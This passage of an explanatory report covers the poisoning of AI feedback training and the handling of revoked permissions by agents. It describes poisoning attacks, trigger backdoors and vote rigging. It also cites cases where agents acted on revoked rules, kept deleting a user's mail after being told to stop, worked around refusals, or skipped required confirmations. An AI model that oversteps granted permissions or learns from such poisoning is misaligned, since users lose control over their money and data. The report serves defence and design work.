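Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. A model guessing between two options would choose the false one half the time, so 51% means the weaker attack made the model unsure about an invented animal rather than convincing it. For facts and news, the model mostly returned to its earlier answers when it had to write its own answers instead of choosing between options. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers.

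The result for insecure code is more worrying, because the effect persisted when the model wrote its own programs. The attack trained the model to switch off the check that a website is genuine, which a programmer might not notice. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write the code both ways, so training only had to make the insecure version more likely.

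In another test, an attacker with privileged access could put any response straight into the training data. The resulting model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of open answers. These rates are an upper bound on what preference training can teach a model, and no ordinary user could achieve them this way.

Standard tests would probably not reveal the attack, since the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed. The training method seems to matter, though. With DPO instead of KTO, the false choice appeared in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open answers. These effects are much weaker than those with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable. Nobody ran the attack on a commercial system, which may have safeguards that the open models lack.

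### Does honest feedback dilute false feedback?

In a real product, false feedback would usually be far less than 10% of the total, but even a small share may do harm. In the false news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the attacker's answer 73% of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor, which made the models write gibberish only when the input contained a particular trigger. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the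 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The attacker in this study writes the poisoned documents, which a user who can only click thumbs-up can't do. Souly and colleagues also ran a smaller test on fine-tuning, a later stage that trains the model on example answers. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference there either. But they didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages of training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them.

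The number of poisoned examples probably matters more than their share when the honest data don't address the same question. Nobody else's text contains the secret trigger, and ordinary feedback on poems and recipes doesn't contradict a false claim about the stock market. The ready-meal seller's case differs because honest customers rate the same meals.

In simulations, false votes can change a chatbot leaderboard even when honest votes far outnumber them. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank in a simulation with 1.7 million real votes. In another simulation, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that it took 381 false votes to raise a model with 2,443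 honest votes by four places, and 3,127 to do the same for a model with 47,703. More honest votes therefore make manipulation harder, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) warns that a larger leaderboard isn't exponentially harder to manipulate.

A provider should count how much independent feedback it has on each topic or product. Millions of grocery ratings give little protection against false ratings of a new brand of soup that only twelve people have rated.

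### Limits on each account

The simplest defence is to cap how many training examples each account can contribute. If an attack needs $N$ examples and each account can contribute at most $m$, the attacker needs $N/m$ accounts, rounded up. With a cap of 5, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit the 200 poisoned examples in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* uses the same count in a formula for the cost of an attack:

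$$\text{cost}=\lceil N/m\rceil\,c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{fixed}}$$

Here $c_{\text{account}}$ is the price of an account, $c_{\text{action}}$ is the cost of each vote or rating, and $c_{\text{fixed}}$ covers any preparation. Accounts are often cheap. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that a throwaway phone number, enough to pass many sites' text-message checks, typically costs less than 30 US cents. At that price, 40 accounts would cost up to $12, and even a cap of one example per account would raise this to at most $60. A site that accepts only numbers from trusted carriers might raise the price to about $3 a month per account, or $120 a month for all 40.

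A cap on each account's feedback also has to cover all the feedback the model still learns from. If the cap resets every week and the provider keeps training on old feedback, a single account can contribute 200 examples in 40 weeks. Bursztein suggests an alternative to a fixed cap, which is to give less weight to each additional example from the same account. He also notes that per-account limits are one reason so many fake accounts are bought and sold.

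A recommender could instead make accounts earn their influence by improving predictions. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a system that records how each account's rating changes the prediction for another user. When that user later rates the item, the system can tell whether the change made the prediction better or worse. An account can never do more harm than the good it has already done, plus an allowance of $c/n$. An attacker with up to $n$ fake accounts can therefore do at most $c$ more harm than good in total. With $c=1$ and $n=400$, each new account starts with an allowance of 1/400.

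The seller could still earn influence by rating other products honestly and then use it to rate ready meals falsely. But apart from the allowance, the recommender would end up no worse than if it had ignored those accounts. The measure counts only the immediate change in a prediction, so it misses any harm a false rating does to later predictions.

This protection makes the system ignore useful information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved that any system with this guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with $\log(n/c)$. With $c=1$, preparing for 160,000 fake accounts instead of 400 roughly doubles the amount discarded. No useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to discard everything that honest raters contribute.

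### Learning that tolerates false rewards

A provider can also choose a learning algorithm that does reasonably well when some feedback is false. Lykouris and colleagues studied this for bandit problems with $K$ options. Honest rewards between 0 and 1 come from a fixed distribution for each option, and an attacker may then change them. The total corruption is

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big|r_t(a)-r_t^{\text{true}}(a)\big|$$

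where $r_t^{\text{true}}(a)$ is the honest reward for option $a$ in round $t$ and $r_t(a)$ is the reward after the attacker's change. Since one false rating can change a reward by at most 1, 200 false ratings add at most 200 to $C$.

Standard algorithms can fail with far less corruption, because after the early rounds they rarely or never retry options that looked worse. Over $T$ rounds, an attacker can make them permanently drop the best option by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to $\log T$. For 1,000 rounds, $\log T$ is only about 7.

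Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of such an algorithm side by side. The fast copies make most of the decisions and are easy to fool. The slow ones receive only a small random share of the rounds, so they see only a small share of the false ratings. A copy that handles one round in 200 would see on average one of 200 false ratings. When a slow copy rejects an option, all the faster copies have to drop it too. The regret is at most of order

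$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{KC+\log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT)$$

where $a^*$ is the best option and $\Delta(a)$ is how much worse option $a$ is on average. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$ in advance. Regret grows in proportion to the corruption, and Lykouris and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid such growth if it also has the best possible rate on clean data. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) later improved on their method, and it can tolerate a significant amount of corruption with almost no loss.

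These guarantees assume that honest tastes stay fixed. When Marta's approval of meat dishes falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the change uses only 0.5 of the variation budget for drifting preferences. Under the theory of corruption, however, every dinner after the change counts as corrupted by about 0.5, for a total of about 25 over 50 dinners. A provider that relied only on corruption-robust learning would therefore treat Marta's honest feedback about her new diet as a long run of false feedback.

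### Making honesty the best strategy

Some users exaggerate their feedback to get more of what they like, without wanting to damage the system. In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a provider must choose one dinner for two customers. The first cares only about price and the second only about flavour. Dish A is worth 0.5 to each of them. Dish B is worth 0.75 to the first customer and nothing to the second.

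With honest feedback, dish A beats dish B by 1 to 0.75. If the bargain hunter pretends to dislike flavour as much as the other customer enjoys it, dish A's apparent total falls to 0.5. Dish B then wins, and the bargain hunter gets a dinner worth 0.75 instead of 0.5.

A learning method is strategyproof if no one can get a better result for themselves by lying, whatever the others report. For each person $i$ and every false report,

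$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^{\text{honest}},D_{-i}))\big]\ge\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^{\text{false}},D_{-i}))\big]$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy learned from the data, $J_i$ is its value to person $i$, and $D_{-i}$ is everyone else's feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that existing methods for combining several people's preferences don't have this property, and that a single strategic person can make one of them learn an almost arbitrarily bad policy.

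In the worst case, a strategyproof method that learns from $k$ people achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has. This is because a classic voting theorem implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by making stronger assumptions. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature of the possible results, then takes the median for each feature. Medians resist exaggeration, so if five people value low prices at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3 and stays at 3 even if the last person claims 1,000. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

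The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons each person makes. One part of the bound on lost benefit grows with $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of people, so doubling $k$ requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep that part the same. The method therefore suits a panel of paid raters much better than a million customers who each give feedback only twice a year. The guarantee also requires that rewards be weighted sums of known features, and that the choice of policies be wide enough to combine those features freely.

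Another option is to pay people according to a rule that rewards honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) explores this for dividing up resources, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Their own definition covers only one person who lies alone, so it gives no guarantee against a seller who uses several hundred accounts to move the median.

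### Choosing whom to ask

Fake accounts are powerful partly because their owner decides what they rate. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, studied this problem in Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts. To become public, a note needs support from people who usually disagree. The core algorithm predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

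$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u f_n$ is high when the user and the note share a viewpoint. What remains is $i_n$, the note's support across viewpoints, and it normally has to exceed 0.40. A thousand ratings from one political camp may therefore achieve less than a few from both.

Selvam and colleagues showed that fake accounts can build rating histories that make them look like people with opposing views, and then agree with each other. In simulations based on real data, up to 10.7% of the notes in the lower half of the quality scores could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. Ten accounts would cost about $30 a month. The calculation covers only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards, including one that checks for accounts that repeatedly vote together.

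X has since added a check based on ratings that it requests from contributors. If a note scores very differently among these contributors than among everyone who rated it, the note doesn't become public. An attacker's account can then help only if X happens to request a rating from it. If X asked a random 1% of users, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost from about $30 to about $3,000.

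Marta's provider could do the same by asking a random sample of 1,000 customers about the ready meals and ignoring volunteered praise. If the seller has 400 accounts among 100,000 customers, the sample would contain about four of them. But people don't always answer, and fake accounts may be more likely to reply than busy customers.

Evidence other than the feedback helps when a claim can be verified. Before rewarding an output, a provider can check supposed financial news against reliable reports and run a security scanner on code. Bursztein advises against letting feedback trigger penalties directly, and recommends first assessing whether it is authentic and combining it with other signals. Matters of taste often can't be checked this way. Repeat orders are better evidence than star ratings, but a seller can also buy its own products if the extra sales are worth more than the purchases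 cost.

Delaying the use of feedback gives a provider time to find and remove fake accounts. A company that retrains every five hours may release a model trained on a campaign's false feedback before anyone notices, and would then have to restore an earlier checkpoint. Waiting a month would stop some of these campaigns, but the model would take longer to learn about real changes in users' preferences.

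Applying each user's updates only to that user prevents most of the harm to others, but the system loses what it could have learned from everyone. A provider could try to share only factual corrections and keep personal preferences separate, as Li and colleagues did with their two adapters. But a false fact that an attacker presents as a correction would go into the shared part.

### Attack, minority or change of mind?

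Suppose 400 accounts that used to ignore ready meals start praising them in the same week. The seller may own the accounts. They may instead belong to people with coeliac disease, who can't eat gluten and have just discovered that the meals are safe for them. Or a new recipe may have improved the meals, in which case other customers will soon agree.

A system that responds quickly to the new recipe would also help the seller, especially if it uses a short window or steeply discounts old feedback. But a system that ignores sudden clusters of feedback would fail the people with coeliac disease. An attack can also coincide with a real change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that a small attack at such a time can greatly slow a system's adaptation to the change.

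Providers can use several rules to separate these cases, and each can block some honest feedback.

| Rule | How well it stops attacks | Honest feedback it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore accounts with unusual ratings | Catches crude campaigns but misses accounts that mostly imitate ordinary users | Minority tastes |
| Require support from people who usually disagree | Works unless fake accounts build opposing histories | Anything that only one group likes |
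| Let accounts earn influence | Limits the damage from a known number of accounts | Useful ratings from newcomers |
| Ask a random sample | Makes extra accounts much less useful | Small groups, which the rest outvote |
| Wait for the pattern to last | Stops short campaigns | Real changes, until the wait is over |
| Check outside evidence | Works well for facts and code | Experiences that nobody else can verify |

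Of these defenses, looking for unusual accounts is the riskiest for people with rare tastes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a statistical test that compares each account's votes with those of typical users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of typical users would vote that unusually. Among 100,000 honest customers with typical tastes, the test would flag about 1,000. It would flag people with rare tastes more often, because it can't distinguish unusual votes from dishonest ones.

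Coordinated feedback isn't necessarily dishonest. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) simulated a large group of users who deliberately interacted more with content that a minority liked. Recommendations for the minority improved significantly, while the system's overall accuracy barely changed. A provider that blocked these users for giving strategic feedback would have made its product worse.

A random sample limits a group's influence to its share of the customers. It doesn't show whether the group is honest, because 400 real people with coeliac disease would account for about four members of a sample of 1,000, just like the seller's 400 accounts. But this may not matter for the shared model, since neither group should change what everyone else is offered.

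The provider can therefore avoid much of the conflict by applying the same feedback to different users at different speeds. Praise for ready meals can immediately change the recommendations for the account that gave it. This helps a person with coeliac disease, while a seller's false praise affects only the recommendations shown to its own accounts. The provider can then extend the change to people with similar needs as evidence accumulates, and to everyone only if a random sample of users agrees. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers some theoretical support for this approach. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do while protecting every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes.

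This compromise fails when everyone needs a fast change. If a batch of lettuce makes people ill, the first dozen complaints should also change what other customers are recommended. The provider could stop recommending the lettuce at once and have someone check with the supplier, since a day without lettuce does customers little harm. But a seller could then stop recommendations of a competitor's product by filing a dozen false complaints. The pause should therefore end quickly unless the check confirms the problem, and the complaints should enter the shared training data only if it does.

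## When a user withdraws permission to act

Marta approves forty payments, then revokes the assistant's access to her bank card. If a system tries to learn what she permits by averaging the forty approvals and one refusal, it estimates her approval rate at 40/41, or about 98%.

Discounting old data hardly helps. With a steep discount of $\gamma=0.9$ per payment, the estimate is still 90%. It stays there because no payments follow the revocation and all the old results lose weight at the same rate. A change detector that needs four rejections in a row won't react either, and the training data for a model would contain one revocation against forty approvals. Methods for following preferences avoid overreacting to a single event, but a single revocation has to override all the earlier events.

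Some systems learn from past permissions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that trains a small classifier on a programmer's approvals and denials. After five approvals for one file, the agent is less likely to ask about that file in later sessions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that predicted people's decisions about data access with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it was confident. That is good accuracy for predicting a preference, but an assistant that acted on twenty confident predictions a week would still get about one wrong every week. Even a correct prediction only shows what the user would have answered if asked.

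Hedwig has two protections against this. Before consulting the classifier, it checks fixed rules in software that the model can't override. Programmers can also revoke one learned preference without deleting the rest.

### Where the old permission survives

Removing the card from the assistant's settings may not be enough, because by then the permission has usually spread beyond those settings. After Marta revokes it, the assistant might still have all of the following.

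| Place | What is left | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that baskets under €80 need no confirmation | The store must stop returning the note to any agent. |
| Sub-agent | A helper that the assistant sent to order cat food, with its own copy of the permission | Every permission derived from Marta's must end too. |
| Queue | Friday's order, already scheduled | The system must check the permission again when the order runs. |
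| Credential | An open login session at the supermarket, which has the card on file | The session must end, or the payment service must refuse it. |

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and that a stored preference can silently set the details of an action. The 435 works they surveyed focus more on accumulating and retrieving such stored information than on governing it or giving it up.

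### Revoked rules in agent memory

Many memory systems use soft revocation: they mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it. This lets someone check later which rule applied on an earlier date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops an agent from acting on the record.

Researchers gave five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) an old rule that allowed something harmful and a new rule that forbade it. In one of nine scenarios, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent then queried the memory system with an ordinary question, read the results and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models each made every choice ten times.

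Two systems returned the old rule with the mark showing it was revoked, and both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. One likely reason is that the old rules tended to use more absolute wording, which similarity search favours. The agent saw the text of both rules but not the mark, so it couldn't tell which was still in force. The table shows the share of 1,620 trials on these two systems in which the agent took the unsafe action.

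| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction in the prompt to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A filter that checks the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| A filter at the store that withholds revoked records | 0% |

The output filter had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the text of the revoked rules. The filter at the store works because the agent never reads the revoked rules.

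One of the two systems, mem0, has such a filter by default, but the researchers had switched it off. With the filter on, mem0 produced no unsafe actions in the same 810 trials. The 43.1% figure combines the rates for Graphiti as shipped (44.2%) and mem0 with its filter off (42.1%).

The rate also depended heavily on the scenario. It was 81.0% when nothing else in the prompt opposed the action and 12.9% when the prompt explicitly forbade it, although the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways. Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%. More capable models did no better, which makes sense if the necessary information was missing.

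Default mem0 did well because the researchers had entered the revocation in its own format. When they gave the systems only plain text saying that the rule had changed, every system sometimes or always lost the revocation:

- Cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded it. In all nine scenarios they stored both rules without marking the old one.
- Zep recorded it in six scenarios but didn't pass the mark on, so an application using Zep couldn't filter by it.
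- Graphiti recorded it in four scenarios and made the mark visible, but still returned the old rule by default.

Marta would probably revoke access by writing "stop using my card" in a chat. If the provider relies on the memory system to interpret her message, it may end up with two contradictory notes, neither of which takes priority.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records as the agent reads them. It withholds those marked as revoked, then looks for pairs that contradict each other and withholds the older one. With plain-text updates, it brought unsafe actions on mem0 to zero, but on Zep it only reduced them from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. It also wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records across the six configurations. An early version guessed which record was older from the order of the search results. On one store without dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the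 revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records when it can't date them and reports the conflict.

Even a perfect filter can fail once an agent has acted on the old rule and recorded its decision, because the new note isn't marked as based on that rule. When the researchers put such notes directly into Graphiti, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs despite the filter, rising to 83.1% two steps later. When they let Graphiti process the notes, it discarded most of them, and the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

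Asking another agent to review the decision didn't help, because the reviewer read the same store. When one agent had acted unsafely, an independent reviewer also chose the unsafe action 96.3% of the time. Filtering what every agent read brought the rate to zero, as long as the filter was in place before any agent acted on the old rule. So when Marta revokes access, the provider should also look for notes its agents wrote while relying on that access.

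### When two grants overlap

It isn't always obvious what a revocation ends. Suppose Marta lets her partner Jonas use her card, and Jonas passes that permission to the assistant. This may be the assistant's only permission, or Marta may also have given it permission directly.

| | Only through Jonas | Through Jonas and directly |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the card today | Marta, Jonas, the assistant | Marta, Jonas, the assistant |
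| After Marta revokes Jonas's permission | Marta | Marta, the assistant |

A list of who has access today is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the assistant may still pay tomorrow. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, studied how much a system has to remember to answer such questions. They consider $N$ people or agents who pass one permission along a chain that starts with its owner. Each may also have received it directly from someone further back. There are $N(N-1)/2$ possible extra grants of this kind. None changes who has access now, but any of them could decide who keeps it after a revocation. That makes

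$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

histories that look the same today and require different answers later. For the example with Jonas, $N=2$ and there are two. With $N=10$ there are about 35 trillion, although a database needs only 45 bits to tell them apart. The memory required is small, but it has to contain the right facts, and a summary of current permissions omits them.

Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions, the same revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A pair counted as right only if the model answered both cases correctly. Given a summary of the history of at most 256 tokens, four open models each got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they each got 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from the summary. The two summaries in each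 of those pairs were identical, so better reasoning could not have helped.

In another experiment, models kept their own notes on permissions as events arrived. The notes had a length limit, but a complete and exact record would have fit within it. The table shows how many of 96 pairs the models then answered correctly.

| What the model read before answering | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 | 61 |
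| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| An exact record of the grants | 94 | 88 |

Some of the notes were wrong. When one revocation was supposed to end several dependent grants, Gemma's notes failed the consistency check in all 32 pairs, for example by keeping a grant but losing the one it depended on. Gemma also misused good notes. In the tests with expiring grants, its notes passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

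Choi and colleagues compared a permission check that only advises the agent with a hard gate that blocks unauthorised actions. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two runs, one with the advisory check and one with the gate. All eight went through with the advisory check, while the gate blocked all eight. The gate prevented the harm but did not improve Qwen's judgement, which was equally poor in both runs, with no pair fully correct.

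### Stopping work that has already begun

A gate blocks only the new actions that pass through it, and Friday's order may already have reached the supermarket. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why the usual signs that an agent has stopped aren't enough to establish that its work has ended. A service can acknowledge a cancellation while the work continues. The assistant's program can exit after handing a task to another company. Revoking a login token doesn't cancel an order already placed with it, or end a second login derived from the first.

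They propose a fixed sequence:

1. A central record retires the grant, so that no one can issue further permissions under it. At the same moment it fixes the list of services to contact and of messages still in transit.
2. Each service that could carry out a protected action, such as charging the card, puts up a "fence" and refuses every later request that relies on the retired grant.
3. The system accounts for everything that depended on the grant. Each task must have ended, have been accepted before the fence went up, or have moved to another valid grant. Messages sent must also match messages received, since an order travelling between two services appears on neither's list of open work.
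4. The system reports that the revocation is complete, that something is still running, or that it can't tell. A timeout never counts as success.

The central record has to retire the grant before the services put up their fences, or the assistant could still issue new permissions after the fences were up. The accounting has to come after the fences, or an order could arrive just after a service had reported that nothing was pending.

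Even this sequence leaves a gap. If Marta revokes access at 14:00:00 and the payment service starts blocking charges made under that access three seconds later, any charge it accepts in between will stand. The protocol can ensure that the charge appears in the final account, but can't reverse it. It also can't make an agent's provider delete what the agent has already read, or recover groceries that someone has eaten. A refund is a new transaction, and the assistant needs permission to request one.

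Work that an agent does for more than one user needs separate treatment. Suppose Marta and Jonas have each independently authorised the same agent to watch prices, and Marta withdraws her permission. Stopping the agent would interrupt its work for Jonas, but leaving it alone might let it keep using Marta's permission. Zhu and Wang would let the agent continue only after an explicit switch to Jonas's permission, and only for exactly the same remaining task.

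All 17 test cases produced the expected result. Actions that were already scheduled still ran when the system only cancelled the task or only retired the grant, but not when it also put up fences, even after a restart. However, no real payment company or shop took part, and the guarantee covers only services that can block and report pending work. If the supermarket's website can't do this, the system should tell Marta that nobody knows whether Friday's order will arrive.

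Marta can block charges more simply through her bank, because every charge to the card has to go through it. Blocking the card would also stop her own purchases, so the assistant should have a separate virtual card number from the start. She can then cancel that number without knowing which agents or shops have a copy.

### Four rules for permissions

These results support four design rules.

Permissions should be kept in an enforced record outside the model. The filter at the store and the hard gate both worked where prompts and advice did not. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. In a small test by Shukla and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,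 had written instructions to check certain changes with the programmer, but did so for only two of the four changes that needed it. Hedwig's policy software caught all four, but also asked two unnecessary questions.

Enforcing a user's recorded permissions still requires identifying what each action does. Yan had a language model sort tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that a user could forbid a whole category. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. This matters less for Marta's card, since the payment service can already identify a charge.

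A withdrawal should take effect at once, without waiting for more evidence. If Marta pressed the button by mistake, her groceries come late, but an assistant that keeps paying because it suspects a mistake spends her money without permission. The assistant also has to determine what her withdrawal covers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a programmer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. After Marta revokes her card, an assistant could likewise buy the lentils with her store credit. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Until Marta says which she means, the assistant should not look for another way to pay.

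A system should not use inference to widen a permission. Approving forty baskets doesn't authorise one twice the size, and permission to buy food doesn't cover a kettle. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also click "allow" when they are tired or in a hurry. A system can safely use inference to narrow a permission. If a basket looks unusual for Marta, the assistant can ask about it even though her permission covers it.

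Grants should expire, so that a 90-day grant lasts at most 90 days after Marta forgets about it. The expiry date must be in the enforced record, since models' own notes on expiring grants were unreliable in the tests by Choi and colleagues. But ten 90-day grants would produce about forty renewal requests a year. To reduce this number, low-risk permissions could have longer terms, and any permission could lapse early if nobody uses it. Regular use shouldn't renew a grant automatically, because it shows only that the assistant is still acting, and Marta may have forgotten that it is.

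### How people answer approval prompts

Asking Marta before every action may not make these rules safer, because the evidence suggests that people soon stop reading the questions, a problem known as approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

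Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, but that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as the prompts accumulated. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of 107 practitioners also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported incidents partly to failures of user review, including 80 in which users had let the agent act without prompts.

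People also respond to permission prompts by granting too much. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in effect permits nearly anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

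Standing rules could in principle reduce the number of questions without this problem. Yan tested them with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| How participants controlled the assistant | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
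|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Their own standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and only 16 to "never". They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. The actions were fictional, and the comparison with the automated reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, the result suggests that a permission system can't rely on "ask" as its safe option.

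Asking users fewer, more important questions seems to work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have more opinions about plans, but a plan also gives them something they can judge. Running Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, reduced its prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. For Marta, the equivalent would be limiting the assistant to one supermarket, a virtual card and €80 a week. It could shop freely within those limits and would ask only before going beyond them.

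The system should not infer permission, even if Anthropic's classifier judges requests better than tired people do. The classifier looks for commands likely to cause harm, and an ordinary weekly shop with a revoked card doesn't look harmful. The system should therefore check the permission record first, then use the classifier to block risky actions among those the record allows. Since August 2026, Claude Code has used the classifier by default for new sessions on individual and team plans. This spares people many prompts, but a default is weaker evidence of what they have authorised than a choice they made themselves.

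A user can stop an agent without waiting for an approval prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced constant approval with supervision, which works only if the agent stops when interrupted.

### When user and employer disagree

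Suppose Marta also uses the assistant at work, where it orders lunches with a company card and signs the emails in her name. She wants the assistant to stop, but her employer wants the lunches to continue.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is about conflicts between users and online platforms, but its definition of a delegation right is a starting point here. Zhang and Xu define it as an account holder's revocable authority to let an automated agent use privileges the account holder already has. The agent can't have more authority than the person it acts for. On this view, Marta may withdraw the agent's access to her own accounts, and her employer may withdraw its access to the company's.

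The lunch orders need permission from both the company and Marta, since they use the company's money and Marta's name. Zhu and Wang's system can represent this as two grants that are sufficient only together, so withdrawing either one stops the action. Neither side can then restore permission that the other has withdrawn.

| What the assistant uses | Who can withdraw it | What the other side can still do |
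|---|---|---|
| Marta's own card or private email | Marta | The employer can provide a company card or account. |
| The company card | The employer | Marta can ask for it back or order lunch herself. |
| Marta's name on company orders | Either of them | The employer can have the orders sent in the company's name. |

Existing products give employers much of this control. Anthropic lets a company's administrators switch off Claude Code's automatic mode for everyone and forbid actions even when an employee requests them. These settings fit the principle that the stricter rule wins, because they can only restrict the agent. An administrator setting that kept an agent acting in an employee's name after she had told it to stop would violate that principle.

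Giving both sides a veto can harm other people. If Marta ran the payroll instead of the lunches, she could stop everyone's wages the night before payday by withdrawing her permission. The assistant should still stop acting on her permission at once. The employer can then restart the job under its own permission, with someone else responsible for it. This requires a record, made before the dispute begins, of who owns each account. Without one, the assistant would have to work out ownership from the conversation, which would mean inferring a permission again.

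## When a user withdraws permission to learn from their data

By autumn, when Marta objects to training on her data, the provider has used her purchases to train more than a hundred weekly versions of the shared model. The provider can leave her data out of the next update and delete her rows from the log, but neither step changes the current weights, which still reflect what she bought.

### What the law requires

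The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data in the European Union. A provider that trains on its customers' data would usually rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets it train without asking them, provided the training is necessary for a real and lawful purpose that the customers' interests don't outweigh.

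Marta's options depend on which basis the provider chose. The table summarises the main ones, which come from the regulation's article on consent and its chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*.

| Marta's step | When she can take it | What the provider must do |
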